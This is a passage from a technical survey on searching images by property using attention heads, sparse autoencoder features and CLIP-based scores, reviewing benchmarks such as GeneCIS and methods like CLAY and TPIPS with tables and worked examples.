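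These numbers cover the whole ranking, but a search uses only the top few components. Suppose we take a ranking of DeiT's 65 components and swap the first three with numbers 11 to 13. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.987, but a search with k = 3 would use three different components. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore only weak evidence about whether the three components with the highest scores are the best three.

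Searching with example images depends more on whether the score ranks properties correctly within a component, because the score gap compares one component's scores for different properties. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested this ranking and found lower averages for every model except DINOv2, so the ranking that image search relies on most is usually the less well supported one. The averages were 0.531 for DeiT, 0.628 for Swin, 0.681 for MaxViT, 0.714 for DINO and 0.716 for DINOv2.

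### How independent is the check?

The two rankings come from similar calculations. The component score correlates a mapped contribution with the sum of all mapped contributions, and the reference correlates the same mapped contribution with CLIP's vector. CompAlign brings that sum close to CLIP's vector, with an average cosine distance of 0.17 for DeiT. If the distance were 0, both measures would compare the same component with the same vector, using the same texts, and would differ only in details such as whether to make the text directions orthogonal first.

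So a fairly high correlation was to be expected, and some of the observed values are surprisingly low. The check is still useful, because averaging over orthogonal directions could have poorly summarized how components respond to the actual texts. It supports the formula for the score much more than the claim that a component with a high score represents the property as people see it.

CLIP may also rank images more accurately by some properties than by others. On a toy dataset of coloured shapes, *FocalLens* (2025) found that CLIP's representation separates shapes well but colours much less well. However, that test compared images with other images. The reference ranking compares images with texts, which may reveal information that is hidden when whole image vectors are compared.

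*CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this. It projects CLIP's whole image vectors, rather than selected components, onto directions derived from texts about the wanted property. On computer-generated pictures of simple objects, this raised mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 100, from 19.9 to 67.9 for colour but only from 18.1 to 22.2 for texture. CLIP's vectors evidently hold usable information about colour, so CLIP may be adequate for judging colour, but there is less reason to trust it on texture.

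Projection onto text directions lets through information about other properties, a problem that *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) calls semantic leakage. Its method refines the text directions and adds a denoising step to suppress the leakage. The component score uses a similar projection without these corrections, so part of a component's score for pattern may come from another property whose texts point in similar directions.

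### What can be said in reply

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that the components' specialisation must come from the model and not from the alignment with CLIP, because the search with example images runs in the model's own space. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity. The alignment maps can affect which components enter the sum, but they can't make the model's own vectors for a handbag and a leopard similar. If the scores were meaningless, the components chosen for pattern should have returned no more pattern matches than any others.

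The reply would be stronger with a control. The galleries contain a partial one, since the same query gives different results with the components for pattern than with those for fabric. But they show no results from the whole vector or from random groups of components, which were an important comparison in the Waterbirds experiments.

Another objection is that Balasubramanian and colleagues used the same ImageNet validation images to train CompAlign's maps, compute the scores and run the searches. The maps could fit these images better than new ones. DeiT needs 66 maps, one for each component and one for the leftover vector. Together they have more than 20 million adjustable numbers, and the validation set has only 50,000 images. Training for at most one pass, with a penalty that keeps the maps close to rotations, limits this risk. The problem affects text search more than image search, which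 uses the maps only to choose components. Running the text search on a different collection would show how much the overlap matters.

If Balasubramanian and colleagues really chose the property values arbitrarily, picking "linen" and "velvet" without trying alternatives, they did not select the lists to get good results. But four shapes and five patterns are a small sample of the possible ones, and the paper doesn't report how much the chosen components change with other lists. The tuning of k is a narrower problem because it affects only the galleries for example images. The "forest" and "beach" gallery uses fixed groups of three, and the rank correlations don't involve k.

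Human judgements would provide a reference that doesn't depend on CLIP. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements on roughly 24,000 sets of three generated images. For each set, five people chose the image that differed most in a given respect, such as colour, pose or background. A component search could be tested on the same task. For colour, it would compute the similarity of each pair with the colour components, take the most similar pair, and predict that people will choose the remaining image. Wang and colleagues found that even the strongest vision-language models often disagree with people about one specific aspect of similarity. CLIP is much older and simpler than those models, so its agreement with a component score is a poor substitute for human judgements.

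## Retrieval scores on labelled image collections

With a labelled collection, unlike a gallery, researchers can run thousands of queries, count failures as well as successes, and compare methods on the same images. Neither founding paper scored its property search this way, so the evidence in this section comes from related methods.

### Precision at k

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are correct. If a search returns five images and the first, third and fourth are correct, its precision at 5 is 3/5 = 0.6. The order of those five images doesn't affect the score.

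Average precision takes the order into account by averaging the precision at each position that holds a correct image. In the first case this gives (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81, and in the second (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.48. Averaging each measure over queries gives mean precision at k and mean average precision.

The labels determine what these scores measure. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, has labels for 80 kinds of object. If the query is a red bus, a green bus counts as correct, so a high score on COCO doesn't show that a method can search by colour. The scores also depend on how common each object is. If 40% of the images contain a person, a random ranking has a precision of about 0.4 for people.

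### Choosing heads by where they attend

*Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* deals with photographs that contain several objects, only one of which interests the user. The user marks that object with a point, a box or an outline, and the method then works as follows:

1. For each head in the last attention layer, it adds up the attention weights that the class token gives to the marked patches.
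2. It keeps the five heads with the highest totals and sets the outputs of the others to zero.
3. It multiplies the outputs of the five heads by the total number of heads divided by five, which roughly preserves the strength of the layer's output. With 12 heads, the factor is 2.4.
4. It runs the rest of the model as usual and ranks the collection by cosine similarity.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a bicycle and the user draws a box around the dog. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the patches in the box ranks above one that gives them 0.1.

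This method keeps everything that earlier layers added to the class token and changes only the last layer's share, so it differs from a search that uses only the selected components. In the standard version, the selection applies only to the query image, so the stored vectors of the collection stay the same. Selecting the same five heads for the collection images as well gave similar results.

The researchers tested the method on COCO (5,000 query images and 118,287 to search), PASCAL VOC (4,952 and 16,551) and Visual Genome (9,880 and 82,904). Each labelled box served as a separate query, and a result counted as correct if it contained an object of the same category. The table shows mean precision at 100, in per cent, for an ordinary search and for head selection.

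| Model (heads in last layer) | COCO | PASCAL VOC | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small (6) | 54.8 → 54.9 | 77.2 → 77.4 | 30.1 → 30.1 |
| DINOv2 base (12) | 57.4 → 60.6 | 78.6 → 80.9 | 29.6 → 31.4 |
| DINOv2 large (16) | 58.4 → 61.3 | 77.8 → 80.3 | 29.1 → 30.2 |
| DINOv2 giant (24) | 58.5 → 60.7 | 78.3 → 79.6 | 29.1 → 29.9 |
| CLIP base (12) | 52.6 → 55.7 | 71.5 → 73.8 | 29.3 → 30.1 |
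| CLIP large (16) | 54.7 → 58.0 | 71.4 → 74.2 | 28.9 → 30.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The largest is 3.3 points, or about three more correct images among the first 100. The small model gains almost nothing, which is unsurprising because keeping five of its six heads removes only one. The researchers suspect that six heads are too few to specialise in different objects. This fits their finding that five was about the best number for the small model, so keeping fewer would not have helped. In the giant model, a single head gave the best result on COCO.

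They also compared head selection with foveal attention, an existing method that strengthens attention to the marked region in the last four layers. Foveal attention raised precision by at most 0.7 points, though it did slightly better than head selection in the small model. Combining the two usually worked a little better than head selection alone.

About half of the gain depends on the rescaling. For the large DINOv2 model on COCO, an ordinary search reached 58.4%, head selection without rescaling reached 59.8%, and head selection with rescaling reached 61.3%. The paper doesn't report a test with five random heads rescaled in the same way, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on choosing heads that attend to the object. The Waterbirds results show that choosing heads at random can help too.

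### When masking and cropping work better

A simpler way to focus a search is to change the query image. Masking blanks out everything outside the box, and cropping cuts out the box and enlarges it.

Masking did badly on COCO and Visual Genome, but on PASCAL VOC it beat head selection, by 82.4% to 79.6% with the giant DINOv2 model and by 0.1 points with the large one. In PASCAL VOC, 38% of the query images contain only one object, so masking often removes only background. Without those images, head selection led with the large model, by 77.9% to 77.2%. With the giant model, it led only on images with at least five objects.

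Cropping depends heavily on the precision of the box. The researchers simulated careless users by shifting and resizing each box at random, by up to 40 pixels each, or roughly 7.6% of the width and height of a COCO image. These are the results on COCO:

| Model and method | Exact box | Imprecise box |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, cropping | 67.3% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 large, head selection | 61.3% | 60.6% |
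| CLIP large, cropping | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| CLIP large, head selection | 58.0% | 57.6% |

With DINOv2 and an exact box, cropping beats head selection by six points, which is more than head selection ever gains over an ordinary search. With imprecise boxes, cropping does worse than an ordinary search. CLIP does worse with crops even when the boxes are exact. The paper treats cropping as a separate task because it changes the object's size and removes its surroundings, but someone trying to find an object would still have to choose between cropping and head selection. Head selection is the safer choice if the user only clicks or draws a rough box. On COCO, the large DINOv2 model scored 61.2% with a single click, almost as much as with an exact box.

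### Heads without names

The five heads have no names, and the method selects them anew for each query. A head that attends to the dog in one photograph may attend to a bicycle in the next. If the user draws a box around a striped towel, the selected heads might represent its stripes, its shape or the fact that it is a towel, and the box doesn't show which the user wants. The results therefore show that choosing heads can help a search for an object, but they don't test whether a head named "colors" helps a search for colour.

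*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* selects heads without names or marked regions. Its genetic algorithm starts with random sets of heads to suppress, keeps the sets that best separate matching captions from similar wrong ones, and recombines them. It needs only 1,000 captioned images. Suppressing the selected heads in a Large CLIP model raised the share of COCO captions for which the right image ranked first from 43.9% to 46.3%.

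On another benchmark, the choice of heads raised the Base model's average score from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for other images. The heads that hurt a search through photographs seem to be useful for other kinds of image, so a list of "detrimental" heads is specific to the images used to find it.

### GeneCIS and search by a stated property

Scoring a search by property requires labels that depend on the property, since two images can match in colour and differ in everything else. Vaze, Carion and Misra built the GeneCIS benchmark for this purpose in 2023. Each query consists of an image and a keyword, with an average of 13.8 candidate images according to *MagicLens* (2024). The four tasks are to focus on an attribute, focus on an object, change an attribute and change an object. In the last task, the correct image for the keyword "car" shows a similar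 scene with a car added.

Only the two focus tasks resemble the component searches, because in the change tasks the correct image differs from the query in a specified way. The usual score is recall at 1, the share of queries for which the correct image ranks first. Random choice would average about 7% across the four tasks.

*Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists results for CLIP. Wang and colleagues report results for several newer models, including their own Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity metric (TPIPS).

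| Method | Focus on an attribute | Focus on an object |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP, average of image and keyword | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Model trained by the makers of GeneCIS | 19.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 30.85% | 18.11% |
| TPIPS | 31.35% | 19.95% |

Adding the keyword's vector to the image's vector made CLIP worse at focusing on attributes. This makes sense because the word "colour" is a poor description of any particular colour, so the sum moves towards images that match the word instead of images that share the query's colour.

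The scores are not strictly comparable. For the attribute task, Wang and colleagues enlarged the labelled boxes by 30% and increased the resolution of small crops, which may account for part of their lead over the older results. They also note that some modern vision-language models had GeneCIS in their training data. *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and combines its own measurements of some older methods with published figures for others.

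### CLAY

Lim and colleagues designed CLAY to search by a property without changing the stored image vectors. For a property such as location, ChatGPT writes related phrases, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors. Singular value decomposition finds the 50 directions along which these vectors vary most. CLAY rotates the image vectors so that their average lines up with the average text vector, projects them onto the 50 directions, and compares the results by cosine similarity.

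CLAY raised the mean average precision of a Base-size CLIP model on photographs of people labelled by action, location and mood. The score rose from 43.0 to 66.0 for action, from 47.0 to 55.4 for location and from 53.0 to 57.9 for mood. Lim and colleagues also generated a test collection of 7,325 pictures of objects and 6,745 of people. On this collection, the score rose from 12.9 to 47.8 for an object's colour and from 41.8 to 82.4 for the background behind a person.

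Most of the benefit comes from the projection itself. On the photographs of people, the average score over the three properties was 47.7 for plain CLIP, 57.9 with a simple projection and 59.8 with the rotation and a correction for the curved shape of the space.

Larger models can score higher, but they are slower. Qwen3-VL-Embedding averaged 76.0 on the same photographs when it encoded both the query and the collection for a given property, compared with 62.5 for CLAY with a Large CLIP model. But it must encode the whole collection again for each new property, so switching properties took 12.7 seconds with only 100 images, compared with 0.09 seconds for CLAY.

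### TPIPS and human judgements

Wang and colleagues built TPIPS by training Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B to predict the votes in their odd-one-out collection.

Agreement is how often a randomly chosen person would pick the same image as the model. Two people agree 67.5% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. The version of TPIPS suited to retrieval reached 64.1%, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model. DreamSim, which measures overall similarity and ignores the stated property, reached 50.5%. The GeneCIS model reached only 44.9%, so a model that accepts a property as input does not necessarily use it well.

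Even TPIPS doesn't isolate a property completely. When the query was a picture of two ducks and the property was the number of objects, it scored other pairs of ducks higher than pairs of other things. For their retrieval galleries, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.3 times the overall similarity from the score for the chosen property to bring up images that looked different in other ways, which is similar to the aim of the component score gap.

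### The missing comparison

None of these property-search studies compares its method with a search that uses selected heads. Lim and colleagues compared CLAY with plain CLIP and SigLIP, trained retrieval models and large vision-language models. Wang and colleagues used general similarity metrics, embedding models and chat models as baselines. The baselines in *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* don't select heads. Prompt-guided head selection was compared with masking, cropping and other ways of directing attention, using only object labels.

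It is unknown whether CLIP's colour heads would find images of the same colour more reliably than CLAY. CLAY is the most relevant comparison because it can use the same CLIP model, needs no training and can switch properties quickly. It also stores only one vector per image, while a component search must either store each component's contribution separately or fix the list of properties in advance. Outperforming the whole CLIP vector would not justify this extra work, since a simple projection onto text directions already outperforms it. The attribute task in GeneCIS would be a suitable test.

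### Retrieval heads in vision-language models

Several studies from 2026 use the term "retrieval head" differently, for heads in the language model of a generative vision-language model. This language model receives the output of an image encoder and answers questions about the image. The heads find a relevant region or image within the prompt and do not search a stored collection.

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around an object described in words. They scored each head by how much attention it gave to the correct region while the model was writing its answer. Disabling the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while disabling 20 random heads had little effect. With the highest-scoring heads disabled, the models still wrote valid coordinates, but the boxes were in the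 wrong place.

Models built on the same language model also had their retrieval heads in much the same positions, even when their image encoders differed. Disabling the heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B at the positions found in Magma-8B reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. This is good evidence that the mechanism is in the language model.

The selected heads may depend on prompt length. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified heads using prompts of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Only 60% of the image-retrieval heads were the same at both lengths, compared with 71% of the text-retrieval heads.

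Attention shows where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in four models with 1,152 heads each. A "pointer" head gives most of its attention to the right image among several in the prompt. To find "writer" heads, the researchers trained a small retrieval model on each head's output and tested whether it could pick out the right image from 1,200 candidates. Retrieval succeeded 47% to 60% of the time with the best writer heads, and 8% to 10% with the median head.

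Only 35 to 47 heads were among both the 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers. The researchers then disabled different groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero while the model processed the question. Disabling heads that were both pointers and writers reduced accuracy most consistently. Disabling pure pointers had a weaker and less consistent effect, and disabling pure writers had almost the same effect as disabling random heads.

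A single pointer head can still choose images very well. On Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as whether the image that contains a sofa also contains a bottle, one head picked the right image out of ten in 79% to 84% of cases. CLIP scored 57%, SigLIP 65% and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B 75%. The comparison favours the head, as Park, Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the head can use the question's context and the individual image patches, while the other models compare one vector per image with a separate text vector.

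Prompt-guided head selection uses only the pointer criterion, since it ranks heads by their attention to the marked region. Some of its five heads may therefore attend to the object without adding much information about it to the image representation. The component score avoids this problem because it uses what a component writes. The results from these four language models don't show whether pointers and writers differ as much in an image encoder.

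## Retrieval and maps from sparse autoencoder features

An attention head often represents several properties, because a model has far fewer heads than there are concepts to represent. Even the heads that Gandelsman and colleagues could give a clear role, such as counting or location, track many aspects of that role. Some researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's vectors into thousands of directions. Each direction is a learned feature that ideally stands for a single concept, such as blue feathers or sand.

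### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a vector x from inside the model, such as one token, into a long list of activations. There is one activation per feature, and most of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to rebuild x. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this version:

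$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x-b_{dec})+b_{enc}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The two b vectors are learned offsets. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of all the activations weighted by λ, pushes most of them to zero. Training needs images but no labels. Stevens and colleagues used tokens from layer 11 of a Base-size CLIP model and expanded each token's 768 numbers into 24,576 features.

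Suppose tokens have two dimensions, the offsets are zero, and there are three features: "stripes" at (1, 0), "sand" at (0, 1) and "towel" at (0.6, 0.8). For the token (2.2, 1.6), an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75), (−1, 1) and (0, 1.25) computes 1, −0.6 and 2. ReLU changes the −0.6 to 0, so only "stripes" and "towel" are active. The decoder returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which is the original token.

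"Stripes" and "sand" could also rebuild this token exactly, with activations of 2.2 and 1.6. The training objective favours "stripes" and "towel" only because their activations add up to 3 instead of 3.8, so the penalty is smaller.

The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 0.1, lowering the "towel" activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. However, because k is fixed, a blank wall gets as many features as a crowded street.

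### Searching from a marked patch

Stevens and colleagues built a search in which the user marks one or more patches of an image:

1. The vision transformer produces a token for each marked patch.
2. The encoder turns each of these tokens into feature activations.
3. The program adds up the activations over the marked patches and picks the features with the highest totals.
4. It returns the images from a collection on which these features are most active.

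When the wing of a blue jay was marked, the search returned images with similar blue feathers. The paper shows examples like this one but gives no retrieval scores.

They also tested some features by lowering their activations. They decoded the result and added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changed. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature on every patch changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and hardly affected the rest of the scene. These interventions are better evidence than a gallery, but they are also selected cases.

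Another of their examples shows that a few images can give the wrong idea of what a feature detects. A CLIP feature was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The most similar feature they found in DINOv2 was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. They conclude that training with text gives CLIP cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. That is plausible, but failing to find a feature in one dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

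### Searching by a named concept

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trains one autoencoder with several values of k at once. The autoencoder reconstructs each vector from its strongest feature alone, from its strongest two, from its strongest four, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors. The few strongest features therefore learn to give a rough reconstruction, and the weaker ones fill in the detail.

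The main results are a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the original and reconstructed vectors, about 80% of activations at zero, and over 120 named concepts. In one version with 6,144 features, 83% of activations were zero on ImageNet, which leaves about 1,050 active features per image. The reconstruction is less impressive than it sounds because the CLIP vector being reconstructed has only 768 numbers.

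Zaigrajew and colleagues name a feature by comparing its decoder direction with CLIP's vectors for a list of words, then checking the match. Their 120 named concepts cover about 2% of the features in even the smallest dictionary for this model. The other features may still be useful, but a user can't search for them by name.

For a concept search, they raise one feature's activation in the query image, decode the result into CLIP space and look for the nearest images. With an Irish police car as the query, they raised the "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30. The query remained the best match, but a German police car became the second. When they instead compared feature activations directly, the second match was the same type of vehicle from another angle. Again, they show only examples. Since their autoencoder uses CLIP's final image vector, its features have no positions in the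 image and can't produce heatmaps.

### Scores on labelled collections

In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) measured retrieval with learned features on seven datasets. They trained an autoencoder with 18,432 features on last-layer SigLIP 2 tokens from ImageNet images, allowing 16 active features per token. To describe an image, they added up each feature's activations over the image's 729 patches and kept the 16 largest totals.

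They then treat features as words and apply BM25, a standard formula for text search. BM25 gives rare words more weight:

$$\mathrm{IDF}_i=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)$$

where N is the number of images and n_i is the number in which feature i is active. In a collection of 1,000 images, a feature present in 990 of them has a weight of 0.01, and one present in 10 has a weight of 4.56.

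The table shows how often the first result belonged to the same class as the query. The two-stage search uses the features to select 200 candidates, then ranks them using the ordinary image vector.

| Dataset | Whole image vector | Features only | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 76.7% | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| Cars-196 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 91.8% |
| Aircraft | 70.7% | 52.3% | 70.4% |
| Pets | 91.2% | 77.1% | 91.1% |
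| Flowers-102 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 76.2% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| Food-101 | 95.4% | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| Average | 85.9% | 72.1% | 85.7% |

Accuracy is about 14 points lower on average with features alone than with the whole vector. The two-stage search is nearly as accurate as the whole vector, but it also uses the whole vector for its final ranking. Textures are the closest of the seven to a property search, and accuracy with features alone is only 1.5 points lower on them.

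The 200 candidates retrieved using the features included an image of the right class for at least 99.3% of queries on every dataset. This result is strong for the 200 bird species but not for the 37 pet breeds. If all classes were equally common, 200 randomly chosen images would include the right class about 63% of the time for the birds and about 99.6% of the time for the pets.

Accuracy depended heavily on sparsity. In a test on birds with a smaller dictionary, it fell from 50.8% with 16 active features per token to 39.6% with 64 and 3.8% with 128. Han, Park and Seo explain that with so many active features, most appear in nearly every image and are no longer useful for distinguishing images. BM25 mattered less, as a plain inner product came within 2% of it on most datasets, since keeping only 16 features per image already removes most of the uninformative ones.

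The search never uses the features' names, so these scores don't show whether a feature means what a person would say it means.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Plotting a feature's activation on each token gives a heatmap of where the feature is present. Unlike the heatmaps from heads, it doesn't show how much each token contributes to the image representation, because the class token may take little from a patch where the feature is strong.

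A feature may also be most active on a patch that didn't cause the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. When they traced the activation back through the network, they found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and that attention had moved the information to the floor token.

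A test of this tracing method started with a blank image and inserted patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster with the patches that the method ranked highest than with those where the feature was most active. The gain was only modest for features that are active in the expected place.

To see how common the problem is, they inspected the first 100 features of each layer in a Large CLIP model. Misplaced features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. The sample was small and judged by eye, but the results suggest that most activation maps in late layers are in roughly the right place. The exceptions included abstract concepts such as "three" and "knight in armour".

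### Tests against human concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with human labels for bird photographs and everyday scenes. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the right images. A label may require several features because an autoencoder can split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

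A feature can match a label by coincidence. For example, a feature that responds to branches could match the label "striped" if striped birds usually sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain breast changed to a spotted one, or an umbrella removed from a street. Their score rises when the features for the added property switch on and those for the removed property switch off. If the "spotted" features are active in an additional 40% of the pictures after editing, and the "plain" features in 30% fewer, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

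Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored near zero on this test, as they should. Some established measures failed the same check. CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours, was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues had used CKNNA as evidence that their features preserve the structure of CLIP's representation.

The trained features responded to the edits, but none matched the bird labels nearly as well as simple classifiers trained on the same vectors with labels. The vectors therefore hold information that the autoencoders didn't isolate.

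Larger dictionaries were not always better, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. For TopK autoencoders on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The search systems above use 1.5 to 6 times as many features as the largest dictionary in this test, but their training images differed too, so their best size may be different.

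In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a feature is enough to predict its activations. One model captions the image patches that activate the feature. A language model uses the captions and activations to write a description, then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

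The researchers tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the vectors, but their average interpretability scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee understandable features. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one set-up, the score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the test depends on what the patches show.

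In a survey with 16 participants, the language model's scores correlated with people's at r = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the comparison covered only two features and 14 images. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may also come from captions that miss the relevant detail. Some of their autoencoders were hardly sparse, with about half of all features active at once. I therefore take the low scores as a warning about these autoencoders, not as an estimate for learned features in general.

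### How many features can steer the model

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output as its name predicts. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature at a time to a very high value on all patches and measured how CLIP's match with 5,000 words changed. A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to one word, while an "apache" feature spread it over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

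Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold for steerability. The others may have no clear effect, work only in combination, or represent something outside the 5,000 words. A feature that fails this test could still be useful for retrieval.

Steering a sampled quarter of the autoencoder's features reached about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the layer's neurons. But the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so each sampled neuron reached more words on average than each sampled feature. The autoencoder's advantage comes from its larger number of features.

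Joseph and colleagues also removed features linked to misleading cues. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, removing features for blond hair raised the worst group's accuracy at classifying gender from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer, though the gain reached 14 points when other groups were allowed to lose up to 4%. Removing neurons chosen in the same way had almost no effect on either dataset. On RTA-100, whose images contain misleading text, removing 495 features raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points.

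### Training sparsity into CLIP

An autoencoder trained after the model can only approximate it. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better to make CLIP itself sparse. They widen its final layer 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, and apply ReLU so that none can be negative. Training still matches images with texts and needs no reconstruction loss. In the trained Large model, only about 365 of the numbers (0.66%) are active for an image.

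| | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active share | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| COCO, right image first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| COCO, right caption first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity does not reduce average classification accuracy, whereas classifying with an autoencoder's reconstructed vectors lowered a smaller CLIP model's accuracy by about one point on the same tests. But retrieval gets worse, and more so in the sparser version, which is a serious drawback for image search. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. The wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which might explain some of the classification gains.

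Most features respond to both images and words, so the words that activate a feature most strongly can serve as its name. One feature responds to dogs in photographs, in logos and as written text. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

Qin and colleagues report that these features are also more interpretable, with a Clarity score of 0.56 on ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for two existing autoencoders and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. But Clarity is higher for features whose images look alike overall, so it is a poor guide for property search. A good "striped" feature should be active on towels, zebras and shirts, and it would score low because those images look so different.

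### Features compared with heads

| | Attention heads | Autoencoder features | Sparse CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 384 in the Large model | 24,576 in Stevens and colleagues' dictionary | 55,296 |
| What one must train | Nothing for CLIP, linear maps for other models | An autoencoder for each model and layer | A new CLIP model |
| Sum of the parts | Exact, if one includes the MLPs and the starting vector | Approximate, and only for the vector that the autoencoder reconstructs | The features are the output |
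| Typical name | "colors" | "blue feathers" | "dog" |

One can also get finer parts without training. Gentile and colleagues split a head's weights into 64 directions. Doing this for all 384 heads would give 24,576 directions, which happens to be the size of Stevens and colleagues' dictionary. Unlike an autoencoder's features, the directions within a head must be at right angles to each other.

Finer parts aren't always better for retrieval. A feature such as "blue feathers" works well for finding one property value. Matching the colours of any example image would take a whole group of colour features, while a single colour head may already cover many colours. A narrow feature can also leave gaps in a broader one. If the dictionary has a feature for zebras, the "striped" feature may stay inactive on zebras, and a search for stripes would miss them. Klotz and colleagues list this problem,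 feature absorption, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Combining features could fix it, but someone would have to choose the group, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did with heads.

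## Token heatmaps and how well they match object outlines

A component search ranks whole images, while a heatmap shows which patches of a single image account for its match with a text.

### Building a map

To make a heatmap for the text "dog", Gandelsman and colleagues take the contribution of each patch i, summed over all the attention heads, and compute its inner product with CLIP's vector t for the text:

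$$s_i(t) = \langle c_{token}^{i},\, t\rangle$$

These scores form the map when laid out on the patch grid. A map for a single head is one way to check the head's name. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, one location head's output best matched the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to this match were those showing the tower.

A token with a large contribution may score highly with almost any text, because CLIP's text vectors have a lot in common. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the maps for all ImageNet classes. They also subtract one text's map from another's, to see which areas make the image more similar to the first text than to the second. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle in front of a wall:

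| | Dog patch | Bicycle patch | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average over all classes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "dog" minus average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "bicycle" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "dog" minus "bicycle" | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

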